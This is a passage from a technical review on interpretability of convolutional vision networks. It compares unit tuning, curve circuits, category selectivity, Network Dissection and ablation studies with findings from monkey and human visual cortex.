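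The property can be anything the experimenter knows how to vary. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) describes earlier work by Carter and colleagues, who found by hand that activity in one layer of InceptionV1 changes in an orderly way with the number of people in a picture, the number of pieces of fruit, and the blur of foliage.

### Showing AlexNet the shapes made for monkeys

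Pasupathy and Connor (2001) found that many neurons in V4, the middle stage of the monkey's visual pathway, respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on an object's outline, for instance a sharp point at the upper left. In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) showed AlexNet the shapes from that experiment. "Artiphysiology" is their word for studying an artificial unit the way an electrophysiologist studies a neuron.

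The set contains 51 closed shapes. According to Oleskiw and colleagues (2014), each outline combines four to eight segments, and each segment has one of five curvatures. Rotating the shapes in steps of 45° and dropping duplicates gives 362 images. Pospisil and colleagues drew them in white on black, with the largest 32 pixels across, and recorded 22,096 units, counting one per channel and treating each processing step within a layer separately. About 13% of the units responded to none of the shapes. The researchers excluded units whose responses were concentrated on fewer shapes, or spread over more shapes, than those of any V4 neuron.

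They then fitted each unit with the model that Pasupathy and Connor had used for neurons. It describes every piece $j$ of the outline of shape $i$ by its curvature $c_{ij}$, from −1 for a sharp notch to +1 for a sharp point, and by its direction $a_{ij}$ from the centre of the shape. The predicted response is

$$R_i = k\,\max_j\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(c_{ij}-\mu_c)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(a_{ij}-\mu_a)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)\right]$$

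This model multiplies a tuning curve for curvature by a tuning curve for direction, and predicts the unit's response from the piece of outline that matches best. The researchers tried 16 values each for the preferred curvature, the preferred direction and the widths of the two curves. Of these 65,536 combinations, they kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses. For example, the responses of unit 113 in the second convolutional layer had a correlation of 0.78 with the predictions of a model tuned to a sharp point at the upper left.

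Before correcting for noise in the neurons' responses, which lowers the correlation, the median fit from the second layer upwards was somewhat better than for 109 V4 neurons. After the correction, the V4 median was higher than that of any layer. Two controls support the result. When the researchers shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, 99% of units had correlations below 0.07, so the model does not fit arbitrary responses well. In an untrained copy of AlexNet with random weights, only 14% of units had correlations above 0.5, and none had correlations as high as the best in the trained network.

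A V4 neuron also keeps its preference when the shape moves within its receptive field. To measure this, Pospisil and colleagues showed the whole set at many positions in a row. With $p_i$ as the list of responses to all shapes at position $i$, their index of position invariance is

$$TI=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(p_i,p_j)}{\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{SD}(p_i)\,\mathrm{SD}(p_j)}$$

The index is 1 if moving the shapes only scales all the responses up or down together, and 0 if the responses at different positions are unrelated. Unit 113 scored 0.7. With the shapes 13 pixels left of centre, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but the correlation with its responses at the centre was almost zero, so it was responding to different shapes.

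| Layers of AlexNet | Median position invariance compared with 39 V4 neurons | Photographs that most excited the ten most V4-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional | Lower | Lines and textures, on or off the edge of an object |
| Third and fourth convolutional | Lower | Parts of object outlines; whole circles |
| Fifth convolutional | Similar or higher | Parts of outlines, often of one kind of object, such as the tops of white dogs' heads |
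| Fully connected | Similar or higher | Objects with rounded tops, such as golf balls, or pointed ones, such as wolves' ears |

Pospisil and colleagues set no cut-off for a match, so they don't report what percentage of units in each layer are V4-like. In a random sample of 100 units from the second fully connected layer, many did better than the average V4 neuron on both measures, but only a few came close to the best V4 neurons.

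### What photographs revealed about the same units

The last column of the table comes from a check with 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The researchers found the patches that excited and suppressed each unit most, then traced the response back through the strongest connections to see which part of the patch had caused it. Unit 113 responded to lines of one orientation, and textures running roughly at right angles to those lines suppressed it. It preferred shapes with a point at the upper left because those shapes have long edges running towards the point. The curvature model's description of the unit was therefore wrong, even though the model predicted the unit's responses to the 362 shapes well. Another unit in the same layer responded as strongly to lines and textures, such as those of a bedspread, as to the outlines of objects.

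The description fit better in the third to fifth layers. One unit responded to the lower edges of light objects, especially dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolf ears and steeples. In the fully connected layers, shape explained only part of the units' responses. In the first two of these layers, the best photograph excited the ten most V4-like units 4 to 5 times as much as the best shape did, and in the last layer more than 8 times as much. The unit for the category "red wolf" still preferred shapes with pointed tops, so even weak responses to white shapes gave some information about the unit. Pospisil and colleagues conclude that the middle layers contain the best working models of V4's preference for curved boundaries. In their reply to the journal's reviewers, they say that only a minority of units match V4 once responses to photographs are considered.

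One of the reviewers' two main objections was that the similarity was unsurprising, because natural images had shaped both systems and earlier research had already established that outlines matter for vision. The other was that convolutional networks are position-invariant by design. Pospisil and colleagues answered the second objection by testing an untrained network with the same architecture. Its fully connected units very rarely reached the median invariance of the trained ones. Applying one filter everywhere means that shifting the image shifts the pattern of activity in the channel, so the response of any single neuron in that channel can still change.

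Pospisil and colleagues answered the first objection by saying that the monkeys grew up in an animal colony and had never seen most of the things in ImageNet, and that researchers still disagree about what V4 neurons do. This is a fair defence, since nobody had made the measurement before. The reviewers had a stronger case for asking for more than a resemblance, because two systems can produce the same tuning in different ways. The best match to each V4 neuron among all 22,096 units predicted the neuron about as well as the five-number curvature model did, but neither this result nor the similar tuning explains how the network computes curvature.

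### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies a smaller group of units in more depth. These are ten units in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b that appear to respond to curves, each at its own orientation. The paper divides the claim that a unit detects curves into four parts: that curves cause the response, that many kinds of curve cause it, that the unit has no other meaningful function, and that the units together cover all orientations.

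The researchers began with optimised images, which showed curves every time, even when the optimisation favoured varied pictures. Next they rotated photographs and plotted the responses of all the units together. Each unit had a roughly bell-shaped tuning curve, and as one unit's response fell, another's rose. They then drew their own curves so they could control radius as well as orientation. The best drawings raised a unit's activity up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, so these units respond far more strongly to simple drawings than AlexNet's deep units do.

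Plotting the response against orientation and curvature gave a triangle, because a tightly bent curve contains many orientations and so excites a unit over a wide range of rotations, while a straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius, excites it weakly over a narrow range. The triangle also had ragged streaks, which a sweep in steps of 20° would have missed. In these streaks, barely visible changes in the drawing moved the response by several standard deviations.

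The units' wide tolerance for radius suggested that they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles and rounded them in stages. A sharp angle excited a unit mainly when one side of the angle lined up with the unit's preferred curve, and the strongest response rose with each stage of rounding. This is good evidence against this possibility, although angles are only one of many shapes they could have tried.

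They also looked at how one unit, 3b:379, responds to ordinary photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the unit's responses. Patches that excited it strongly nearly always contained a curve of the right orientation. But strong responses are rare, and many patches that excited it weakly seemed to have no curve. When each level of activity is weighted by how often it occurs, patches with full or imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total activity. The researchers attributed much of the rest to labelling errors, because tracing the response back to the layer below often revealed a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. That is plausible, but it leaves the claim that the unit has no other function as the least secure of the four. The claim about covering all orientations also needs qualifying, because the ten units leave gaps that other units,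 which respond to curves in two orientations, help to fill.

### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) followed the weights back through the network and found that it builds curve detectors from line and edge detectors, by way of simpler curve detectors in the layers between. Olah and colleagues call such a set of features, together with the weights that connect them, a circuit. To test their account, Cammarata and colleagues wrote a small program that gave a second network hand-designed weights, without copying the trained ones, for hundreds of neurons over five layers. When they showed both networks the same synthetic curves, the handmade units responded much like the trained ones over a range of radii and orientations, but coped less well with changes of colour and texture.

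This case is stronger than one based on tuning curves alone because the methods fail in different ways. An optimised image shows only the extreme of a unit's response. Photographs contain accidental correlations; for example, many of the patches that most excite 3b:379 are of clocks. Drawings remove the clocks but cover only the shapes someone thought to draw. Weights do not depend on the choice of images, but a researcher can interpret them only after working out what the units in the layer below detect. These methods could all wrongly indicate curves only if their different flaws happened to produce the same error.

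The tuning of AlexNet's unit 113 to the 362 shapes was about as good as such tuning gets, but a second method overturned the description based on it. In InceptionV1, a unit one layer further up, 4a:406, also looked at first like something else: a detector of upward-facing curves, with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle, so *Curve Detectors* describes it as a detector of tilted circles.

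The methods are not completely independent, since one group applied them all and expected to find curves. The handmade circuit is probably the hardest test, because it had to reproduce a whole map of responses and could easily have failed. Its success shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to produce the tuning, and the trained weights are the evidence that InceptionV1 uses something similar. Studying ten units this way took months, though the researchers had expected it to take a week and say they understood the basics at first glance.

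### Where simple bars stop working

Before measuring a tuning curve, an electrophysiologist must find the neuron's receptive field, often by moving a bar around until the neuron responds. If the stimuli are off-centre, the curve can be badly wrong, and a neuron with no preferred direction of motion can even appear to have one. In the University of Washington master's thesis *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Fu (2023) tested how well bars map the receptive fields of units whose true maps can be estimated by other means.

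Fu showed units in AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet18 33,984 black or white bars that varied in length, width, orientation and position. For each unit, Fu kept the bars that produced more than half the maximum response and summed them into a map, weighting each bar by the response it produced. Fu then made a reference map from the 100 photographic patches that produced the unit's strongest responses, working backwards through the network to find which pixels had raised the response. To check this map, Fu made a second one by covering small parts of the patches with noise and measuring how much the response changed. In AlexNet, the two kinds of reference map agreed almost perfectly.

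In AlexNet's second layer, the regions located with bars closely matched those in the reference map, with a correlation of 0.81 for horizontal position. The agreement fell quickly in deeper layers, and VGG16 showed a similar decline. ResNet18 had a less regular pattern. The overlap between the two maps peaked at the sixth layer, and the agreement on position rose and fell from layer to layer. Fu suspects that ResNet18's shortcut connections, which let signals skip layers, caused this irregularity, but did not confirm it.

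The failures seem to occur mainly because bars barely excite deep units. The best bar usually produced less than half the average response to a unit's ten best patches, and many units did not respond to any bar, which left their maps blank. Colour explains some cases. For example, a unit in AlexNet's third layer responds to magenta spots near the centre, but mapping it with black and white bars placed its receptive field off to one side. Coloured bars corrected this error but did not change the overall trend. Fu concludes that many deep units need a combination of texture, colour and shape to excite them.

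Both kinds of reference map start from the same photographs, so even if they agree, a unit could still use one region for the photographs that activate it most and another for bars. Even so, a bar map is a poor guide to how a deep unit responds to photographs. Researchers can calculate the outer limits of a receptive field in an artificial network from the filter sizes, but they can't do this when recording with an electrode in a monkey's higher visual areas.

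### From a viewpoint curve to a mechanism

Monkeys have several patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces. In one of them, AL, neurons respond differently to a profile and a frontal view, but about equally to the left and right profiles. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (2024, first released in 2023), Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues looked for the same pattern in AlexNet and worked out why it arises.

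They rendered 225 three-dimensional objects from nine categories, each from nine angles between −90° and 90°. For each object and layer, they made a table $D$ in which $D_{j,k}$ is the dissimilarity between the layer's activity for views $j$ and $k$. Their index is the correlation between $D$ and its left-right mirror image:

$$\text{index}=\mathrm{corr}\left(D_{j,k},\;D_{j,\,10-k}\right)$$

The index is high when a layer responds differently to different views but similarly to mirrored views. If the layer's response doesn't depend on viewpoint, the table contains only noise and the index is near zero. For faces, chairs, aeroplanes, tools and animals, the index stayed below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 at the first fully connected layer. It stayed low for fruit and flowers, which had no clear plane of symmetry. An untrained AlexNet showed no jump.

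The proposed mechanism is that training makes the last convolutional layer equivariant to reflection, meaning that a mirrored image produces a mirrored map of activity, and the next layer then pools activity across the whole map, which discards position. Suppose a channel's activity from left to right is 0, 2, 7 for a left profile. For a right profile it is then 7, 2, 0, and both average 3. A frontal view might give 1, 4, 1, which averages 2. A unit that takes the average therefore responds the same way to both profiles but differently to the frontal view.

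This account makes predictions that Farzmahdi and colleagues could test. If pooling is enough, the learned weights of the fully connected layer should hardly matter, and replacing that layer with a plain average did leave the index much the same. They also trained four copies of a smaller network on different images and labels:

| Training set | Mirror-symmetric tuning to faces |
|---|---|
| Photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle | Considerable |
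| Photographs of house-number digits | Very low |
| Digits, half of them mirrored, with the same ten labels | Considerable |
| The same images, with mirrored digits as ten extra categories | Low |

None of the four training sets included faces as a category. The last two used identical images and differed only in whether the network had to tell a 7 from its mirror image, so whether the tuning appears depends on the task. In another test, on AlexNet, the researchers kept only the pixels that mattered most to a unit and shuffled them in patches. The tuning largely remained, so it depends more on small features than on the overall layout of a face.

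The work started with viewpoint tuning, and the explanation for it came from changing the network and its training. That explanation is still a hypothesis about the brain, and two earlier models produce the same tuning in other ways. The new explanation makes its own prediction that areas outside the face patches should show mirror-symmetric tuning to other symmetrical objects.

### What pushes a response down

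Most of these experiments look for what raises a response. But a neuron that fires steadily when the screen is blank can also be pushed below that baseline. Neuroscientists who recorded from V1 and V4 in macaques found that many neurons are excited by one feature and suppressed by another. They built digital twins of the neurons and used them to predict responses to 1.2 million photographs. They then focused on the neurons with graded responses to most images, which were 315 of the 443 well-modelled neurons in V1 and 168 of the 205 in V4.

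The photographs that most suppressed one of these neurons resembled each other about as much as those that most excited it. In V1, the suppressing images differed from the exciting ones in orientation, but also in spatial scale and texture. For the V4 neurons, similarity to the most exciting and most suppressing photographs together explained an average of 23% of the variation in predicted responses. Replacing the suppressing photographs with random ones significantly reduced this figure. The same pattern appeared in mice. Much of this evidence comes from the twins' predictions, but in the recordings too, the test image with the lowest predicted response usually reduced the neuron's activity below its baseline.

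An artificial unit's output normally doesn't show how far its total input falls below zero, because the network replaces negative totals with zero. Researchers can recover this information by reading the total before that step. For the curve detector 3b:379, the average total over photographs is about −200, and the lowest totals come from curves more than 45° away from its preferred orientation. Straight lines give totals near zero. An ordinary tuning curve hides this difference because it shows almost no response to either the curves or the lines.

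The difference matters when an image contains more than one thing. Suppose two units both respond to a preferred curve with 10 and to an opposing curve with 0, but their totals for the opposing curve are −1 and −9. If an image contains both curves and the inputs add up, the first unit responds with 9 and the second with 1. Neuroscientists test for such effects in V1 by laying a second set of stripes over the preferred stripes, at right angles to them, and measuring how far the response drops.

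## Finding category-selective units and removing them

To measure a tuning curve, an experimenter must change a property in small steps, but many things that visual neurons respond to, such as faces, have no obvious scale. Neuroscientists therefore show photographs from several categories and look for neurons, or patches of cortex, that respond more to one category than to the others. They call this test a localiser because it shows where a patch lies in each person's brain. The patches they study most are the fusiform face area (FFA), the extrastriate body area (EBA), which responds most to bodies, and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds most to scenes. Researchers can run the same test on an artificial network and then remove the category-selective units.

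### Running a localiser on a network

Suppose a researcher shows a network 288 faces, 288 scenes and 288 objects and records one unit. To test whether the unit prefers faces to objects, the researcher divides the difference between the two average responses by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{\bar r_F-\bar r_O}{\sqrt{s_F^2/n_F+s_O^2/n_O}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average response to a category, $s$ is the standard deviation of the responses and $n$ is the number of images. The researcher then compares faces with scenes in the same way. The unit counts as face-selective only if it passes both comparisons, because a unit that responds equally strongly to faces and scenes but less strongly to objects would also pass the comparison with objects.

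A layer can have many thousands of units, so some will pass the test by luck. If 10,000 units have no preference and the threshold lets through 5% of them, 500 will look selective. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 10,000 units then needs a p-value of 0.000005 or less, and the chance of even one false positive in the layer is at most 5%. A less strict correction limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. Neither correction helps if the face images also differ from the object images in another way, such as their backgrounds. Careful researchers therefore test the selected units again on a different set of images.

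A unit can also pass a strict statistical threshold without having a strong preference. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity…*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) required $t$ to exceed 7 in every comparison, which corresponds to a p-value of about 7 in a trillion. But with 288 images per category, $t$ is 12 times the difference between the averages in standard deviations, so a difference of 0.58 standard deviations is enough to pass. If the responses follow bell curves, a unit with that difference responds more to a random face than to a random object only 66% of the time.

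### Two measures of selectivity that disagree

To measure how strong a preference is, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

The unit's average response to its preferred class is $\mu_{\max}$, and its average response to all other classes is $\mu_{-\max}$. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Another common measure is precision, the share of images that belong to the preferred class among those that activate the unit above some threshold.

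The two can give opposite impressions of the same unit. Take 50,000 images in 1,000 classes of 50, and a unit that responds with 1 to 40 of the 50 images in its class and to 1% of all the others, and with 0 to the rest:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (share of the class that excites the unit) | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| False-alarm rate (share of other images that excite it) | 500 / 49,950 | 1% |
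| Selectivity index | (0.80 − 0.01) / (0.80 + 0.01) | 0.98 |
| Precision | 40 / (40 + 500) | 7% |

This unit is almost perfectly selective according to the index, yet 93% of the images that excite it show something outside its preferred class. Images outside the class outnumber those in it 999 to 1, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found the same disagreement in AlexNet. They ran the network on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly and measured 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers. In the last of these layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9 on the selectivity index. Bolei Zhou and colleagues had proposed in 2015 that a unit is an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that excite it most show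 the same kind of object. Several AlexNet units easily met this standard.

Unit 1199 in AlexNet's layer fc6 looks like a detector of Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that excite it most, 59 show Monarchs, and its selectivity index is 0.92. But the collection contains 1,241 Monarchs, so those 59 are only 5% of them, and 72 Monarchs do not excite the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold for detection includes more Monarchs but adds other images much faster. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the best informedness, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The best threshold gave a high score of 0.82, but about 99% of the images above the threshold were not Monarchs. They also measured what share of a class's images excite a unit more than every image from outside the class. The highest share for any unit in the whole network was 8%. They concluded that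 AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers.

The optimised images gave a similar result. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers panels of 100 such images per unit and asked whether the images had an object in common. For 59% of the output units, at least 80% of the volunteers agreed that they did, compared with only 4% of the units in the last convolutional layer.

The measurements are convincing, but the conclusion depends partly on how rare each class is. If the unit in the table had to separate 50 images of its class from only 50 others, its precision would be about 99%, although the unit would be the same. Precision on all of ImageNet matters for using the unit alone as a classifier, but the network's next layer combines it with hundreds or thousands of others, and evidence that is weak alone can be useful in combination. Gale and colleagues accept that calling a unit a "detector"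 is partly a matter of terminology and that unit 1199 responds to something more common in Monarchs than in other classes. Neither a high selectivity index nor a row of nine butterfly photographs justifies the name "butterfly detector".

### Network Dissection

ImageNet's classes describe whole photographs, so a unit that responds to wheels or grass gets a poor score for every class. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, dealt with this by comparing each unit's activity with labelled regions inside images. They collected images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, and added labels for textures, scenes and colours. The result was a list of almost 1,200 concepts. For each unit, the method works as follows:

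1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map, the grid of its activity at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of all these values exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark every pixel above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. The result is called intersection over union.
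5. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest score, provided the score exceeds 0.04.

If a unit marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 150, and 40 pixels are in both, the score is 40/210, or 0.19. The threshold is much lower, at 0.04. Marked and labelled regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8% of their area. That is about 15 times the overlap expected by chance if each region covers 0.5% of the pixels, so the unit has some connection with the concept, but calling it a "detector" overstates how well the two match. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

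Gale and colleagues tested three units that had the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in their networks. They measured each unit's precision, the share of buses among the 60 ImageNet photographs that activated it most. ImageNet includes three kinds of bus, but no unit reached 75% precision, and one had no buses in its top 60. Network Dissection and precision measure different things, since a unit can respond at the location of a bus in a street scene and still respond more strongly to thousands of images without one.

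The list of concepts also limits the results because, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a unit scores badly if it responds to a concept that people understand but that is missing from their data. Each concept on the list corresponds to an English word, so the list has no entry for something like "fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other", the feature that Olah and colleagues eventually identified in InceptionV1. The method may also choose the nearest available word. It labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". People judged that 71% of the method's labels in the fifth convolutional layer described the units' top image patches, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues tested only units that people had already been able to describe, so the figures for all units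 would probably be lower.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human outlines with a program that labels image regions, which expanded the list to 1,825 concepts. They applied this method to VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to aeroplanes, although no label in the training data named an aeroplane. On ImageNet, a threshold on this unit's activity separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, giving both groups equal weight. Like the selectivity index, this figure can be high even when most images above the threshold show something else. Only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes, so if the error rate were the same for aeroplanes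 and other objects, about 1% of the images above the threshold would show an aeroplane.

Later methods use larger vocabularies, but the label still depends on the method. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares Network Dissection with CLIP-Dissect, which takes its labels from a model trained on images and text. For the same units, Network Dissection tends to give concrete labels, while CLIP-Dissect gives more abstract ones such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) lets the user choose the concepts, but computer memory limits how many can be tested at once, and the results remain sensitive to gaps in the list. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) use no preset list. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws it, and the unit's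 response guides the next proposal. They report that, on average, fixed vocabularies had missed about a quarter of the concepts found this way.

### Do networks and brains prefer faces in the same way?

Two studies from 2026 ran localisers on both networks and people and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Dipani and Ratan Murty conclude that selectivity takes a different form in networks than in the human brain. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, conclude that networks largely reproduce the brain's selectivity. Both studies found robust selective units in trained networks but not in untrained ones.

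Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 35 trained networks of many designs. Their localiser had six categories, and they selected a unit for a category only if it responded more strongly to that category than to each of the other five. They compared the selected units with brain scans of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs three times. For each photograph, they averaged the response over all face-selective units in a network and over all voxels in a person's FFA, and correlated the two lists of 515 averages. They did the same for bodies and scenes. Because brain scans are noisy, they divided each correlation by the highest value possible given the noise.

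People were very similar to one another, with a median correlation between one person and another of 0.98 for the FFA, 0.99 for the EBA and 1.01 for the PPA (the correction can push values slightly above 1). The best network was a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. Its agreement with people was lower than people's agreement with each other by 0.32 for faces, 0.25 for bodies and 0.31 for scenes. These gaps grew to 0.43, 0.62 and 0.75 when the researchers compared the whole pattern of activity across units instead of the average.

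The networks' face units distinguished human from animal faces more sharply than the brain's face regions did, and their body units depended more on whether limbs were visible. The parahippocampal place area responded much less to a scene when it contained people, while the networks' scene units were less affected. Different localisers also picked out very different sets of units in the same network, which suggests that the selection depends heavily on the images used.

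Janini and Cichy studied eight ResNet-50 networks trained by self-supervision, on photographs without category labels. They selected units that preferred faces to both scenes and objects, or scenes to both faces and objects, and then confirmed the preference on two other image sets. In the last stage, 3.6% of units were face-selective and 3.2% were scene-selective. In earlier stages, the preferences did not replicate on the new images. The researchers then scanned 32 people while showing them 5,152 images in 40 conditions, such as round objects, rectangular objects, empty rooms and cartoon faces, and compared the networks' and people's average responses to each condition. The correlation between networks and people averaged 0.73 for the FFA and 0.93 for the PPA. Without the images from the preferred category, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.83.

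The networks also reproduced many known effects. Like the FFA, their face units responded more to round objects than to rectangular ones and more to animals than to objects, and they responded to objects that look like faces. But only one of the eight networks responded more to cartoon faces than to objects, and four responded less. Four networks responded more to isolated eyes than to objects, while three responded less. The PPA responds more to an empty room than to several pieces of furniture, but only three networks did the same, and four showed the opposite pattern.

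| | Dipani and Ratan Murty | Janini and Cichy |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 35 of many designs | 8 self-supervised ResNet-50s |
| People | 8 | 32 |
| What they correlated | Responses to 515 single photographs | Average responses to 40 conditions |
| Shortfall from the highest possible value, faces | 0.32 (best network) | About 0.25 (average network) |
| Shortfall, scenes | 0.31 (best network) | About 0.06 (average network) |

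Averaging over a condition can explain a large difference between the studies. Suppose a network and a brain area have the same preferences among conditions but unrelated preferences among the images within each condition, and that both kinds of preference contribute equal variance to the responses. Their correlation over single images is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Each of Janini and Cichy's conditions contains about 129 images, and averaging over them divides the unrelated variance by 129, so the correlation rises to 1/(1 + 1/129), or 0.99. Averaging many scenes together would hide differences such as the PPA's weaker response to scenes with people in them.

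The different measures could therefore explain most of the conflict over scenes, although the studies also used different networks and images. The face results conflict less than the titles suggest. Both studies found a clear shortfall. One found that the networks' units respond differently from the FFA to animal faces, and the other found differences for cartoon faces and isolated eyes. Networks seem to learn broad preferences like those of the brain without learning the same preferences among individual images. Applying both measures to the same networks and photographs would test this directly.

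### What the network loses without a unit

A localiser shows which images excite a unit, but not whether the network uses the unit's response. Ablation tests this by fixing the unit's output, usually at zero, and measuring the network's errors. Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three networks: one classified handwritten digits, one classified small photographs from the ten categories of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and one classified ImageNet photographs. If the networks relied most on selective units, removing those units should do the most damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095 for digits (1 would be a perfect match). For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage, although this result came mostly from the early layers. On ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues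 warned that studying highly selective units, or optimising images for single units, may be misleading.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result for overall accuracy but also measured accuracy on each class separately. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, and the largest drop tended to be greater for more selective units.

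The largest of 365 losses will always look impressive, because some class will do badly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with random mixtures of units instead of single units, and the worst losses were smaller. This is good evidence that individual units specialise.

Both papers can be right because overall accuracy is an average across classes. A drop of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, if removing a unit reduced accuracy on one class to zero, the average would fall by at most 0.1 points. But CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so the same loss would lower the average by up to 10 points, which would be easy to notice. The negative correlation on CIFAR-10 therefore needs another explanation.

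In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from VGG-16. For each kind of scene, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by the damage each caused when removed alone. They used training images for the ranking and new images to measure the effect of removing groups. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) and at choosing among all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%).

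| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not reported |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The ski resort result was typical. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. It is surprising that 20 of 512 units carry nearly everything the layer contributes to a class, although the drop to 53.0% is itself expected, because the researchers chose the units whose removal did the most damage. Units that were important to many classes also matched Network Dissection's concepts better than units that were important to one class or none. This makes sense if the network recognises scenes from objects that many scenes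 share, such as trees.

### Redundancy and the choice of replacement value

A small effect from removing one unit does not prove that the unit's feature is unimportant. Suppose two units each respond to snow with 5, and the network recognises a ski resort when their sum exceeds 3. Removing either unit leaves 5, so the network still recognises the resort, and a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both leaves 0, and the network fails. Zhou and colleagues found that the effect grew as they removed more units from AlexNet. Removing the five units most important to a class lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

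Redundancy depends on training. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and removed more and more units in random order. The five networks that did best on new images kept their accuracy longer than the five that did worst. Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the correct labels. So removing a single unit is likely to reveal least in the networks that work best. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, also spreads information about a class over more units. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to AlexNet's fifth layer, the worst losses from removing single units became much smaller, and Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable units there.

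Researchers also have to decide what value should replace the unit's response, such as zero or the unit's mean. When Morcos and colleagues tried both on networks trained on CIFAR-10, the mean did significantly more damage. A plausible reason is that many units respond with 0 to most images. If a unit responds with 10 to a fifth of the images and 0 to the rest, its mean is 2. Replacing its response with zero leaves four fifths of the images unaffected, whereas replacing it with 2 gives every image the same weak response. For a unit that always responds with between 7 and 9, the mean of 8 would do less damage than zero, which the next layer has never received from it. The damage therefore depends on both the information lost and how unusual the replacement value is, so a result that holds with either value is more trustworthy.

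### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation tests a network that has learned to rely on the unit in question. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn a selective unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training. They added the average selectivity of all units to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\overline{\text{selectivity}}$$

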